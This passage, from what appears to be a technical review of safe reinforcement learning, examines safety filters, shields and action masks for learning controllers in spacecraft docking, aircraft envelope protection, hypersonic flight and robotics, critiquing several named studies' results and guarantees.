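| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

For three of the four filters, agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked in over 90% of episodes when it was on, but in only 19 to 34% when it was off. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Agents trained with a barrier filter and a penalty still docked in nearly 80% of episodes with the filter off, but they broke the speed limit on more than 150 steps per episode. Agents trained with a penalty but no filter broke it about once per episode.

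In three dimensions, the penalised agents docked in 89 to 93% of episodes with three of the four filters, and about as often with the filter off as on. The fourth filter, the barrier with a simulated backup, intervened at practically every step. Agents trained without a filter and penalised for violations docked in 80% of episodes on their own, but in only 3% when this filter was switched on. Agents trained with this filter never docked without it.

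Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to rely on the filter, and that whether a particular agent does so depends partly on its random seed. They saw this reliance more often with PPO than with SAC. However, the SAC results are little use as evidence about docking, because in two dimensions no SAC set-up succeeded in more than 6% of episodes. The reward had been designed with PPO in mind.

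The last row of the table is consistent with the argument about policy gradients. On the pendulum, PPO agents that recorded the executed action scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter on and 307 with it off. Without the filter, they lost control of the pendulum after about 65 steps on average. All the other PPO agents scored about 988 with or without the filter. SAC agents that recorded the executed action scored 985 in both cases, as expected of a method that can learn from actions it did not choose.

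The biased gradient seems a better explanation than the one Hamilton and colleagues suggest, which is that corrections near the limit left the PPO agents too little chance to explore. With the first switch in place, the average correction to these agents' commands was 12.8, although a thrust command could only range from −1 to 1. Their proposed commands had evidently drifted far outside that range, which too little exploration would not cause.

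Agents in the second row trained without any filter, so all four columns should agree when the filter is off, but they range from 68% to 93%. Differences of 20 points between set-ups may therefore be chance. The fall from 96% to 23% is firmer evidence because it compares the same agents with and without the filter.

The other weakness is that the filters did not always keep the spacecraft within the speed limit. Agents trained behind the first switch without a penalty had an average return of −22.5 with the filter on. Only the speeding penalty, which applied in every evaluation and subtracted about 0.1 per step, could make the return that low. The spacecraft must therefore have been over the limit on well over a hundred steps per episode, though possibly by tiny amounts. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this switch for training because agents trained behind it did not become dependent on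 it. If the switch let agents exceed the limit and be penalized, that could be part of the reason.

Overall, they rank training without a filter but with a penalty for violations first, and training behind a filter with a penalty for interventions second. They consider the second the best choice where exploration itself has to be safe, as it does on a real aircraft.

### Faster learning behind a filter

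In other experiments, agents tended to learn faster with a filter than without one. This was true of both Alshiekh and colleagues' shield and Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. A likely reason is that a violation often ends the episode. If an untrained agent has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it reaches step 200 in fewer than one episode in fifty. With a filter, it reaches step 200 every time, so it can start learning about the later part of the task at once. It also doesn't have to learn about states that a good policy would never visit.

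Hamilton and colleagues' own results show some of this benefit, even with the filter off. In two dimensions, agents trained with the first switching filter and no penalty docked in 83% of episodes when tested without the filter, compared with 47% for agents trained with neither filter nor penalty. In three dimensions, the rates were 55% and 23%. But the filter-trained agents in two dimensions still broke the speed limit on about 155 steps per episode, so they had learned to dock without learning the limit. Training with either of the two barrier filters gave no such benefit in two dimensions.

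The two sets of findings are compatible because Alshiekh et al. and Dalal et al. measured how well an agent performs with its filter in place, while the agent's dependence on the filter shows up only when the filter is removed. A filter can speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to find out what lies beyond the limit, but the agent then lacks that knowledge when the filter is gone. Training with an action mask leaves the same gap in principle, though *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* found that its agents still behaved usefully after the mask was removed.

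The size of the speed-up is less certain. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier comparisons and found that some had given the safe agents easier starting states, tuned only the safe agents' settings, or made the unsafe agents keep learning after an unrecoverable crash. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies. Their own results still show a benefit for PPO, mostly in combination with a penalty.

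The type of filter also affects the experience the agent learns from. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents succeeded earlier with barrier filters but reached a higher return with less experience when they used switches. They attribute this to the switch intervening later, which lets the agent try more varied actions. A barrier filter corrects the agent well before the limit, so many of the agent's records are nearly the same.

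If the filter will always stay on, the agent's dependence on it is not a safety problem. Training with the filter also helps performance, because the controller can learn to allow for the filter, whereas one trained without it may work against it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared this approach with adding the filter only after training, in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone. If the filter might fail or switch itself off, as the F-16's collision avoidance system does in some conditions, the designer should penalise interventions and test the agent without the filter in a simulator. Passing that test does not make the filter unnecessary, because even the best of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents still broke the speed limit about once per episode without it.

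### Whether the restriction hides the best policy

An exact filter permits every action that keeps the machine in its recoverable set and blocks all others. A policy that never breaks a limit never leaves this set, so the filter permits all of it. Critics of hard restrictions object that the best policy may lie among the actions the agent is not allowed to try. With an exact filter, this happens only if the best policy breaks a limit. The agent then loses some return, but so would any other agent that respected the limit, because the loss comes from the limit itself.

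*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not prevent an agent from learning the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The filter keeps the agent in the safe set, so the learning algorithm can optimize for the task alone. The paper presents this as the first theoretical answer to a common belief that hard constraints during training limit an agent's eventual performance.

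Real filters are usually more cautious than an exact one, so they reduce the return more than the limit requires. Suppose the best policy overall has a return of 100 but breaks a limit, the best policy that respects the limit has a return of 90, and the best policy that the actual filter allows has a return of 80. If the agent ends up at 75, it has lost 10 points to the limit, 10 to the filter's extra caution, and 5 to imperfect learning. Only the last 15 are worth trying to recover. A stronger backup controller or a tighter bound on the wind may recover the 10 lost to the filter's caution, while recovering the other 5 calls for a better learning algorithm or more training.

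Barrier filters always rule out some safe actions, because they restrict how fast the safety margin may shrink. If the best policy is a late, hard pull-up, a barrier filter blocks it, while an ideal switch would allow it. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a filter and penalised for violations broke the speed limit about once per episode when they flew without one. Barrier filters nevertheless corrected these agents on more than 130 steps per episode. The corrections made almost no difference to how often the agents docked, but they could reduce performance much more on a task that rewards flying close to a limit.

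## Experiments in learning to control aircraft within limits

When an aircraft is losing height, moving the elevator, the hinged surface on its tail, stops the descent only after a delay. The elevator changes the pitch rate, the pitch rate changes the angle of attack, and the extra lift then bends the flight path upwards. A safety filter that looks ahead for less time than this delay can hardly distinguish good commands from bad ones. Several of the experiments in safe exploration on aircraft come from Delft University of Technology, and one of the earliest had this problem.

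### Exploring with warnings near the limits

The Delft work began with *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015), which introduced an algorithm that needs no trusted backup controller. Before each action, the algorithm searches for a backup, a short series of commands that would bring the machine close to a state it has already visited. It uses a bounding model to predict where the commands lead. If the search finds no backup, the agent does not take the action. This discourages extreme commands, because they lead to unfamiliar states from which the algorithm rarely knows a way back. But the machine can't necessarily stay safe from a state just because it has visited it. An aircraft descending at 20 m/s can pass through a height of 39 metres when it is already certain to hit the floor.

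In their 2016 paper, Mannucci and colleagues replaced the search with a score for each command. They divided the state space into tiles and used the bounding model to work out which tiles each command could reach. The agent then took the command with the best score. They compared two ways of scoring, the operative metric and the proximity metric.

The operative metric gives each tile a value of 1 if the agent has visited it, 0 if the agent has perceived it as safe, −100 if it is unknown and −1,000,000 if it may be fatal. A command's score is the average over all the tiles it might reach, so one possibly fatal tile among ten lowers the score to about −100,000. The proximity metric measures how far the predicted tiles are from the nearest visited one, and deducts more when the prediction is widely spread. Designers can weight the variables, and Mannucci and colleagues gave the largest weights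 to those that are hardest to control, such as height.

The agent received warnings near the limits but was not given the limits themselves. After a warning, the operative metric counted every unvisited tile within range as possibly fatal. The agent did have some indirect knowledge of the limits, because the tiles apparently covered only the permitted heights and angles of attack, and it discarded any command that might take it outside the tiled area. There was no reward, and the agent chose every action using the metric alone, so the experiments tested the protection without a competing task.

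In the easier experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly for 150 seconds in a room 10 metres square without hitting a wall. The agent knew only that it could turn at 45 to 60 degrees per second and accelerate at 0.24 to 0.6 m/s². It received a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall. An agent acting at random failed after 9.65 seconds on average, while one using the operative metric completed every run. The latter considered commands lasting up to 2.5 seconds, and a quadrotor needs at most two seconds to turn 90 degrees. The agent could therefore predict far enough ahead to find that turning would avoid the wall.

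With the proximity metric, the agent completed only 44% of the runs, and some of those successes were of little use because it stopped exploring. If the quadrotor turned early in the run, the agent kept turning until the end, because this kept it close to known states. If the quadrotor did not turn early, it slowed down and drifted towards a wall, then tried to reverse, but hit the wall if it was moving too fast.

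The other experiment used an aircraft flying at a constant 300 feet per second. It had to stay within 80 feet of its starting height and keep its angle of attack between 15 degrees below and 12 degrees above its starting value. The elevator's effectiveness was uncertain by 5% either way. Every tenth of a second, the agent set the elevator to −4, −2, 2 or 4 degrees. Warnings began 30 feet from the height limits and 6 degrees from the limits on angle of attack. A successful run lasted 600 steps, or one minute.

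| Choice of actions | Runs completed | Shortest run | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 60 steps |
| Operative metric | 15.7% | 58 steps | 154 steps |
| Proximity metric | 22% | 129 steps | 350 steps |

Mannucci and colleagues blame the agent's short look-ahead, since the longest command it considered lasted only half a second. In a typical run with the operative metric, the aircraft slowly lost height, and the agent did not correct this because every half-second prediction still ended in a safe state. After about 13.5 seconds, every prediction ended in an unsafe state. The agent then chose actions at random, and the run soon ended. With the proximity metric, the aircraft descended more slowly, but the agent tended to keep descending because the descent had become familiar. In one example, the aircraft took about 27 seconds to reach the edge of the region the agent considered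 safe.

According to the aircraft's equations, the largest upward elevator setting raises the flight path by only about 0.3 degrees in half a second, so the agent could see little of its effect. Levelling out from a 4-degree descent takes about 1.3 seconds and 20 feet. A warning 30 feet from the limit was therefore early enough for a pull-up, but after half a second a pull-up and a further descent looked almost the same to the agent. The warning may even have discouraged the agent from pulling up, because an aircraft that had never pulled up before would have to pass through unvisited tiles, which the metric had just marked as possibly fatal.

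A longer look-ahead would not have helped much with tiles this wide. Two aircraft in the same tile could differ by 3.6 degrees in pitch, which at 300 feet per second changes vertical speed by almost 19 feet per second. After two or three seconds, the prediction would have covered so many tiles that nearly every command would have looked dangerous. The 5% uncertainty about the elevator was small by comparison. Halving the width of the tiles in all four variables would have reduced the problem, but it would have raised the number of tiles from 390,625 to over six million.

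If the agent's designers had used the limits, they could have found the recoverable set by deletion before the flight, and the agent would not have needed a long look-ahead. With such coarse tiles, that set might have been very small or empty, but the designers would have learned this before the agent flew.

Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) presented both approaches in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. They report that SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation but is not sufficient for systems with more complex dynamics. For those systems they proposed OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics, and tested it in a simulation of aircraft altitude control. They say OptiSHERPA can handle such systems safely. The 2016 results for the metrics alone would not support that claim, since the aircraft failed in at least 78% of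 the elevator runs with either metric.

### Hypersonic flight with a pruned list of actions

Rastgoftar's February 2026 study gives the agent much more to start with, including a complete list of hard limits and a model of the vehicle. The simulated vehicle cruises at a height of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 m/s, about eight times the speed of sound. Its state consists of height, speed, flight path angle and mass. The agent sets the throttle and the angle of attack directly, so the model leaves out the slow response to the elevator that caused so much trouble at Delft.

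The hard limits apply to dynamic pressure, load factor, heating rate and Mach number (the vehicle's speed divided by the speed of sound). The Mach number must stay between 4 and 15, but Rastgoftar gives no figures for the other limits. In his model, the heating rate grows with the cube of the speed, so flying 10% faster at the same height increases it by a third.

There is no hard limit on height, although the other limits imply one. At a given Mach number, dynamic pressure is proportional to air pressure, which increases as the vehicle descends. If the limit on dynamic pressure were 100 kilopascals, for example, a vehicle that had to stay above Mach 4 could not fly below about 17 kilometres.

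Height, speed and flight path angle have soft limits, which form a box extending 8 kilometres, 800 m/s and 5 degrees either side of the cruise condition. The agent may leave the box but loses at least 50 points of reward per step outside, and earns a bonus for moving back towards it. Rastgoftar calls states inside the box safe and states outside it unsafe. These names are unfortunate, because the box is separate from the hard limits. In the box's lowest and fastest corner, the dynamic pressure is about six times that at cruise, which might well break the vehicle.

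To apply the hard limits, Rastgoftar divides the state space into roughly 10,000 cells. The agent has 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Before learning starts, a pruning procedure deletes unrecoverable cells and gives each remaining cell an action mask that permits 1 to 20 actions. The agent then uses Q-learning, considering only permitted actions when it chooses commands and calculates values.

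An episode lasts up to 400 steps. The next one usually starts in the state where the last one ended, so the agent can practise recoveries that take longer than one episode. After a hard violation, the vehicle starts again from cruise.

Rastgoftar concludes that the mask guarantees safety during both learning and execution. However, the guarantee applies to the cells, and it extends to the vehicle only if each cell represents every state inside it. The procedure tests each cell at one representative point. If the grid covers only the box and has ten divisions per variable, each cell is 1.6 kilometres high and spans 160 m/s in speed. Near cruise, the dynamic pressure in one corner of a cell is about 20% higher than at its centre. A cell whose centre is 5% below the dynamic pressure limit therefore passes the test, even though the vehicle could be 14% above the limit elsewhere in the cell.

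Testing a single point can also prevent the pruning from working. A vehicle in a 5-degree dive at 2,500 m/s loses about 218 metres of height per second, so it takes 3.7 seconds to descend from the centre of its cell to the bottom. If the time step is one second and the speed and flight path angle change little, the calculated next state is in the same cell. The cell therefore appears to lead back to itself, and the procedure never deletes it, even though the dive will certainly break a limit.

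The tiles at Delft have the opposite fault, since they make the aircraft seem to move faster than it does. This error restricts the agent more than necessary but doesn't hide a danger, so it is much better than the reverse when the limit is hard.

It is also unclear which cells the pruning removed. Rastgoftar's formal definition keeps a cell if some action respects the hard limits and leads to a cell that is also kept, possibly the same one. But he describes the simulation as removing the cells from which the vehicle could not reach a designated goal within those limits. Unlike this second rule, the formal definition keeps cells from which the vehicle can fly safely but never reach the goal, and removes cells from which it can reach the goal but not stay safe afterwards.

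This difference matters because of fuel. All 20 actions use at least a quarter of full throttle, which burns about 3 kilograms of fuel per second near cruise, and a 12,000-kilogram vehicle cannot do that forever. With exact dynamics and a realistic minimum mass, the formal definition would delete every cell. A rule based on reaching a goal, like the one Mballo and colleagues used for an aircraft without an engine, seems more suitable.

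The evidence from the simulation is thin. The published plots show one flight with the learned policy. It starts with the flight path angle outside the box, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar does not report whether any violations occurred during training or compare the agent with one without a mask, and he leaves uncertainty to future work. If the guarantee held exactly, the rule for restarting after a hard violation would never apply, so the number of restarts during training would have been a good test of it.

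### A safety layer that learns its own model

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, Feith (2020) studied an agent that was given its limits but no model of the aircraft. The aircraft was a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation, a small business jet. The agent controlled only the elevator and had to learn while flying, which left it a few seconds to gain control.

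This is possible because the agent fits a simple model to its latest measurements at every step. The model predicts the next change in state as

Δs′ ≈ F·Δs + G·Δa,

where Δs and Δa are the latest changes in the state and the command. F describes how the aircraft's motion continues by itself, and G how strongly it responds to the elevator. A linear model like this is accurate only near the present flight condition, but the agent can estimate it quickly and keep correcting it.

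Feith added a safety layer based on the one by Dalal and colleagues, but without their separate phase of data collection. The layer uses the fitted model to predict the state ten steps ahead (0.2 seconds, according to Feith), assuming that the agent holds its proposed command. If the predicted state breaks a limit, the layer instead moves the elevator 0.2 degrees from its previous angle, in the direction that brings the aircraft back within the limit. This correction depends only on the direction in which the aircraft responds to the elevator, so an error in the estimated strength of the response does less harm.

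When the layer predicts that several limits will be broken, it deals with them in a fixed order: load factor, pitch rate, angle of attack, speed and height. An aircraft that is too low therefore cannot pull up so hard that it damages its structure. The order comes from research on recovering aircraft from upsets. Using a fixed order is simpler than solving for a command that satisfies all the limits together, but it may break one limit to stay within another when a different command would have satisfied both.

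Whenever the layer intervenes, the agent also adjusts its policy towards the corrected command, at ten times its usual learning rate. Unlike penalising the agent for each intervention, this teaches it what it should have done as well as that it made a mistake.

To keep the motion smooth, however, the layer never intervenes on two steps in a row, so the command after each correction reaches the elevator uncorrected, even if it is still predicted to be unsafe. This may be tolerable when steps are very short and corrections small, but it means the layer can't guarantee that the aircraft stays within its limits.

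In the main experiment, the aircraft had to follow a changing target height. Learning to control height directly was difficult, so two conventional controllers converted the height error into a desired pitch rate, and the agent learned to produce that pitch rate. The aircraft started at 2,000 metres and 90 m/s. It had to stay between 1,800 and 2,600 metres and between 80 and 130 m/s. The load factor had to stay between −0.5 and 3, the pitch rate between −15 and 20 degrees per second, and the angle of attack between −5 and 12 degrees.

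Feith varied the learning rate, the starting weights of the neural networks and one other setting, which gave 54 combinations. The agent with the layer and the agent without it each had 100 runs per combination. A run failed if the aircraft broke any limit.

| Learning rate (900 runs each) | Share of runs that failed with the layer | Share of runs that failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
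| 0.2 | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 43.0% |
| All rates together | 6.1% | 58.6% |

At low learning rates, the unprotected agent learned too slowly to gain control before the aircraft left its envelope. The protective layer kept the aircraft inside the envelope long enough for the agent to learn, and also trained the agent. This training probably mattered more than the last-moment corrections. An aircraft descending at 10 m/s falls only 2 metres in 0.2 seconds, so such a short prediction gives almost no warning that the aircraft is approaching its minimum height.

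At high learning rates, most failures occurred because the updates to the network grew without limit until the agent commanded an infinite elevator angle and the simulation broke down. With one choice of starting weights, the layer increased the number of failures. Clamping the elevator command would presumably have prevented the infinite commands, but not the faulty learning that caused them.

The total exaggerates the benefit for a designer who can tune the agent beforehand. At a learning rate of 1, the layer reduced failures from 39 to 1 in 900 runs, which is a large improvement but still far below aviation standards. The example flight that Feith plots lasted 300 seconds. If all the runs were that long, one failure in 900 runs is one in 75 flight hours, while designers in commercial aviation have to consider failures that occur once in a billion flight hours.

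Feith also found that the unprotected agent tracked about 15% better at low learning rates, and suggests this could be because it was freer to explore. But the comparison includes only successful runs. At a learning rate of 0.5, for instance, the unprotected agent completed 303 runs and the protected agent completed all 900. The 303 were probably easier than average, so the layer may worsen tracking less than this comparison suggests.

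Another experiment tested whether the agent could adapt to damage. After 56 seconds, the elevator lost half its effectiveness and the aircraft went out of trim, so it no longer held its attitude without correction. Agents with and without the layer both learned to control the damaged aircraft, but those with the layer kept the pitch rate closer to its target. A filter computed in advance from the undamaged aircraft's equations would have been wrong from then on. The fitted model has an advantage here because it adjusts to the change, although its predictions are also wrong for the short time before it does.

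A controller that keeps changing is also hard to certify. Feith notes that the tests and metrics then in use could not certify adaptive controllers, because an engineer cannot show once that the control law is stable and rely on that result afterwards. Run time assurance partly avoids this problem, since engineers certify the filter and its backup instead of the learner. Feith's layer does not avoid it, because its model changes along with the agent.

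### Adding the protection after training

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Gatti (2023) also used a simulated Citation but trained the agent without protection. The agent learned to follow a desired flight path angle during a descent from 10,000 metres. Its only reward was the negative of its tracking error, and it received no information about limits. It learned the task well, with an average error of 17.1% of the average reference angle, but it broke the limits on angle of attack and load factor.

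Gatti then added a shield with two parts. A second agent, trained in the same way but with penalties for leaving the limits, proposes a safe command, and a set of rules determines whether to use it. If the angle of attack is between 2 and 8 degrees, the original agent keeps control. Between 1 and 2 degrees or between 8 and 12, the shield substitutes a scaled-down version of the safe command. Below 1 or above 12 degrees, it uses the full version. Similar rules apply to load factor, and the shield uses the more cautious of the two results.

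With the shield, the tracking error was 24.0%. Part of this error probably arises because the aircraft starts at an angle of attack of 2.4 degrees, only 0.4 degrees above the point where the shield intervenes. Starting a descent reduces the angle of attack, so the shield is likely to override ordinary manoeuvres.

The shield relies too heavily on the backup agent. The agent's penalty for leaving the permitted range of load factors, 0.35 to 2, equals the magnitude of the load factor. It therefore loses 0.3 points at a load factor of 0.3 but nothing at zero, where the violation is worse. Its penalty for a negative angle of attack is the size of the angle in radians, so it loses 0.017 points at one degree below zero, the same as for a tracking error of one degree. An agent trained on this reward may still behave well in most conditions, but the design does not guarantee it. The rules also act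 on the current angle of attack and load factor without calculating whether the backup can still recover from them.

Gatti reports that the shielded controller coped with different starting conditions, biased sensor noise and severe turbulence. These are useful tests of a finished controller, but they do not concern exploration, because all the learning took place in a simulator, where violations did no damage.

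### Easier tasks first

A designer can also reduce the danger of early learning by choosing what the agent learns first. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control* combines safety constraints with a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks in which the agent uses what it learned from one task to learn the next faster. The thesis applies this method first to a mass on a spring with a damper, then to controlling the attitude of a quadrotor with uncertain dynamics. De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen (2022) continued this work in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*.

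A curriculum should reduce the number of dangerous commands an agent proposes, because the agent has already trained on easier tasks when it reaches the difficult one. But the hard protection still has to work at every change of task, because a policy that is safe for one set of dynamics may be unsafe for the next, and the agent can learn this only after the change.

### From the simulator to real flight

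Catak and colleagues' 2024 F-16 study should be considered separately because the learning agent itself provides the envelope protection, with no filter to correct its actions. The agent behaved well in tests, which is evidence that an agent can learn to protect an aircraft, but not that it can explore safely.

The real flights all used quadrotors rather than fixed-wing aircraft. Quadrotors cost less to replace and can hover while a backup controller takes over. Bansal and colleagues' quadrotor learned without crashing, protected by a reachability-based switch, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested policies trained with a safety filter on a real Crazyflie drone. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so these results provide little evidence of how quickly its backup controller would have to act.

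The failure rates in the following table are not directly comparable, because the tasks, the limits and the length of the runs differ.

| Aircraft and study | Known beforehand | Protection | Simulator or flight | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a room, Mannucci and colleagues | Ranges for turning rate and acceleration; warnings near walls | Operative or proximity metric | Simulator | No failures with the operative metric; 56% of runs failed with the proximity metric |
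| Aircraft holding its height, Mannucci and colleagues | Dynamics, with the elevator uncertain by 5%; warnings near limits | Operative or proximity metric | Simulator | 84.3% of runs failed with the operative metric, 78% with the proximity metric |
| Hypersonic vehicle, Rastgoftar | Hard limits and dynamics | Action mask from pruned cells | Simulator | None in the one flight plotted |
| Cessna Citation, Feith | Limits, but no model | Safety layer with a model learned in flight | Simulator | 329 of 5,400 runs failed, against 3,165 without the layer |
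| Cessna Citation, Gatti | Limits; a backup agent trained in simulation | Shield added after training | Simulator | The agent broke limits on angle of attack and load factor when flying without the shield |
| F-16, Catak and colleagues | Limits | None during training; the trained agent protects the aircraft from the pilot | Simulator | None in two tests after training |
| Quadrotor, described by Bansal and colleagues | Approximate dynamics with bounds | Switch based on reachability | Flight | No crashes |

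## When the model, the sensors or the list of limits is wrong

Rastgoftar computed his action mask from the same equations that moved his simulated vehicle, so the only mismatch came from dividing the state space into cells. On a real aircraft, the equations are also wrong to some degree. Suppose a filter assumes that the aircraft can accelerate upwards at 5 m/s², but it can only manage 4. In a descent at 20 m/s, the filter takes over 40 metres above the floor, but the aircraft needs 50 metres to stop descending. Even with the hardest pull-up, it goes through the floor at about 9 m/s.

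The opposite error does much less harm. If the true figure is 6 m/s², the aircraft needs only 33 metres, and the filter intervenes 7 metres too early. A designer who is unsure should therefore plan for the weakest pull-up in a stated range, as with a bounding model. This is simple when the unknown is a single physical quantity, but when it is the probability of an event, the range usually has to come from data.

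### Planning for the worst model in a range

A probabilistic shield requires the probability of each outcome of an action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show why it is unsafe to use the easy method of counting outcomes and treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They replace each frequency with a range.

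Suppose an action sometimes leads to a dangerous state, from which even the most careful policy has a 20% chance of breaking a limit. The action is otherwise harmless, and the designer accepts a total risk of 5%. In 100 trials, the action leads to the dangerous state 20 times. A shield that uses this observed frequency estimates the risk at 4% and permits the action. But the 95% confidence interval for the true probability of reaching the dangerous state runs from about 13% to 29%. A robust shield uses the upper end, where the risk is 5.8%, and blocks the action. If the action leads to the dangerous state 200 times in 1,000 trials, the upper end falls to about 23% and the risk to about 4.5%, so the robust shield permits it.

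To do this for a whole task, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an upper bound β(s) on the risk from each state s. It is 1 in states that already break the rule, and elsewhere

β(s) = min over actions of [max over probabilities in the range of Σ p(s′)·β(s′)].

Taking the maximum means assuming the worst probabilities that the data allow. The shield also tracks the remaining risk allowance. At each step, the agent divides this allowance among the possible next states, giving each at least β(s′). The shield permits the choice if the worst-case average of these shares is no more than the allowance.

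This division avoids the conflict in Heck and colleagues' example of the coin toss and the two rooms, because the agent commits to it before the toss. With an allowance of 50%, the agent can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, and the shield then permits the fatal action only in the left room.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit for every model in the range. They also prove that, under mild conditions and with an exact β, an agent using the shield can achieve as high a return as any safe policy could. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the limit also holds on the real system, during learning and afterwards. They set the confidence that the ranges do so at 95%, which leaves a 5% chance that the data were misleading and some range is wrong. Continued use does not correct a shield built on a wrong range.

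The 5% has to cover every transition in the model at once, so the real intervals are wider than in the example. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states, so a designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible has to cover more than 21 million for each action. No number of trials can show that an unseen outcome is impossible, so the method assumes that every possible transition has a minimum probability. That assumption is awkward for an aircraft, which may meet a gust rarer than that minimum.

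The tests used two versions each of three small simulated tasks: managing a media buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The researchers collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met their safety thresholds, but with few samples the agents earned less reward. With more samples, their reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Agents using the shield based on frequencies often earned good rewards, but with small and moderate samples that shield frequently failed to meet the threshold.

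The permitted risk was 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 50% in the slippery version, both far too high for aviation. A more basic obstacle is that the samples covered every action in every state, including the fatal ones, and nobody can collect such data on a real aircraft. If the data come from a simulator instead, the 95% confidence applies to the simulator, and the guarantee doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the aircraft.

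### Filters that adapt to a changed machine

A range wide enough for every possible mass and friction makes a filter very cautious. An adaptive filter narrows the range by working out from recent motion which conditions apply now. Feith's safety layer did this with a linear model. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a more flexible model that predicts the next state as

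s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks that the researchers train beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes and then leave unchanged. Only the weights b adapt, through a quick least-squares fit to recent transitions. These weights serve as a compact description of the machine's current friction, mass and similar properties, and the policy receives them as an extra input.

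The shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead, usually one or two steps ahead. It then subtracts a margin, based on recent prediction errors, from the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle. With 100 recorded errors and a target of 2% misses, for example, the basic method takes the 99th smallest error as its bound. The margin is twice that bound, because the positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong. The shield picks at random from the best candidates that have some distance left after the subtraction. If no candidate does, it uses the best of the unsafe-looking ones.

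This gives a much weaker guarantee than the hard filters. Kwon and colleagues bound the average share of steps with a violation, and the bound is 2% even if a safe action is always available. At ten decisions a second, that would allow a violation every five seconds on average. The margin also needs data before it can work, so the first 100 steps of each episode run without it.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots, each on four tasks such as reaching a goal among obstacles. In training, they drew the scaling factors for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from 0.3 to 1.7. In the final tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Six competing methods received the true values, while the adaptive agent had to infer them. Kwon and colleagues report that their agent balanced reward and safety better than the competing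 methods, including outside the training range. The protection increased the running time of an episode by 5 to 45%.

Their detailed results are less consistent. In one goal task, the base algorithm broke the limit on 2.50% of steps, and the full method reduced this to between 1.96% and 2.34%, depending on how many candidates the shield considered. In a task with buttons, the base rate was 1.69%, and three of the four versions of the full method did worse, with rates up to 2.43%. Considering more candidates did not reliably help. Kwon and colleagues partly attribute this to prediction errors, which widen the margin and make the ranking of candidates unreliable.

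The largest improvement came with a different base algorithm on a circle-following task, where violations fell from 13.38% of steps to between 2.03% and 4.25%. But the method also changes the training objective to discourage unsafe actions, and that change alone cut the rate to 2.15%, so the shield probably contributed little there. Each setting had only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Adaptation seems useful as an addition to a filter that already covers the plausible range, but these results don't justify relying on it alone.

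### When damage or ice changes the limits

Ice on a wing changes both the dynamics and the limits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Airfoil Icing using Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2014) attributes 388 crashes between 1990 and 2000 to wing icing, and explains that an iced wing can stall at a lower angle of attack than pilots are used to. An angle-of-attack limit set for a clean wing may therefore allow an iced wing to stall.

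Ice can greatly reduce lift even when the de-icing equipment works. The FAA (2022) describes flight tests on an EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop, with the ice that builds up between cycles of the inflatable boots on its wings. The wings had lost 25 to 27% of their lift at the angle of attack where the stick pusher acts to prevent a stall, and more at the stall itself.

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) models icing as a 30% loss of maximum lift and extra drag. For the FAA's example aircraft, that loss of lift raises the stall speed from 64 to about 77 mph. At 92 mph the wings can produce 1.4 g instead of 2 g. Holding the aircraft up takes 1 g, so the acceleration available for stopping a descent falls by 60%, and a descent at 10 m/s takes about 13 metres to stop instead of 5. The recoverable set is therefore much smaller, even though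 the limit on height is the same.

Damage is harder to plan for because there are many kinds. Mballo and colleagues note that damage can alter an aircraft's aerodynamics and shift its centre of gravity in ways difficult to predict. They also argue that tolerance for flight outside the normal range should depend on how much fatigue life the aircraft's parts have left. On that view, two aircraft of the same type may need different limits.

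One remedy is to estimate the new envelope in flight. Catak and colleagues cite a 2020 method that does this for icing conditions using reachability analysis. The inputs are hard to get, though, because nobody on board knows the exact water content of the air or temperature of the wing surface, as the 2014 icing paper points out. The aircraft can measure how much lift it has lost at its current angle of attack, but this doesn't directly show the angle at which the wing will stall. The limit is meant to keep the aircraft from flying up to that angle to find out.

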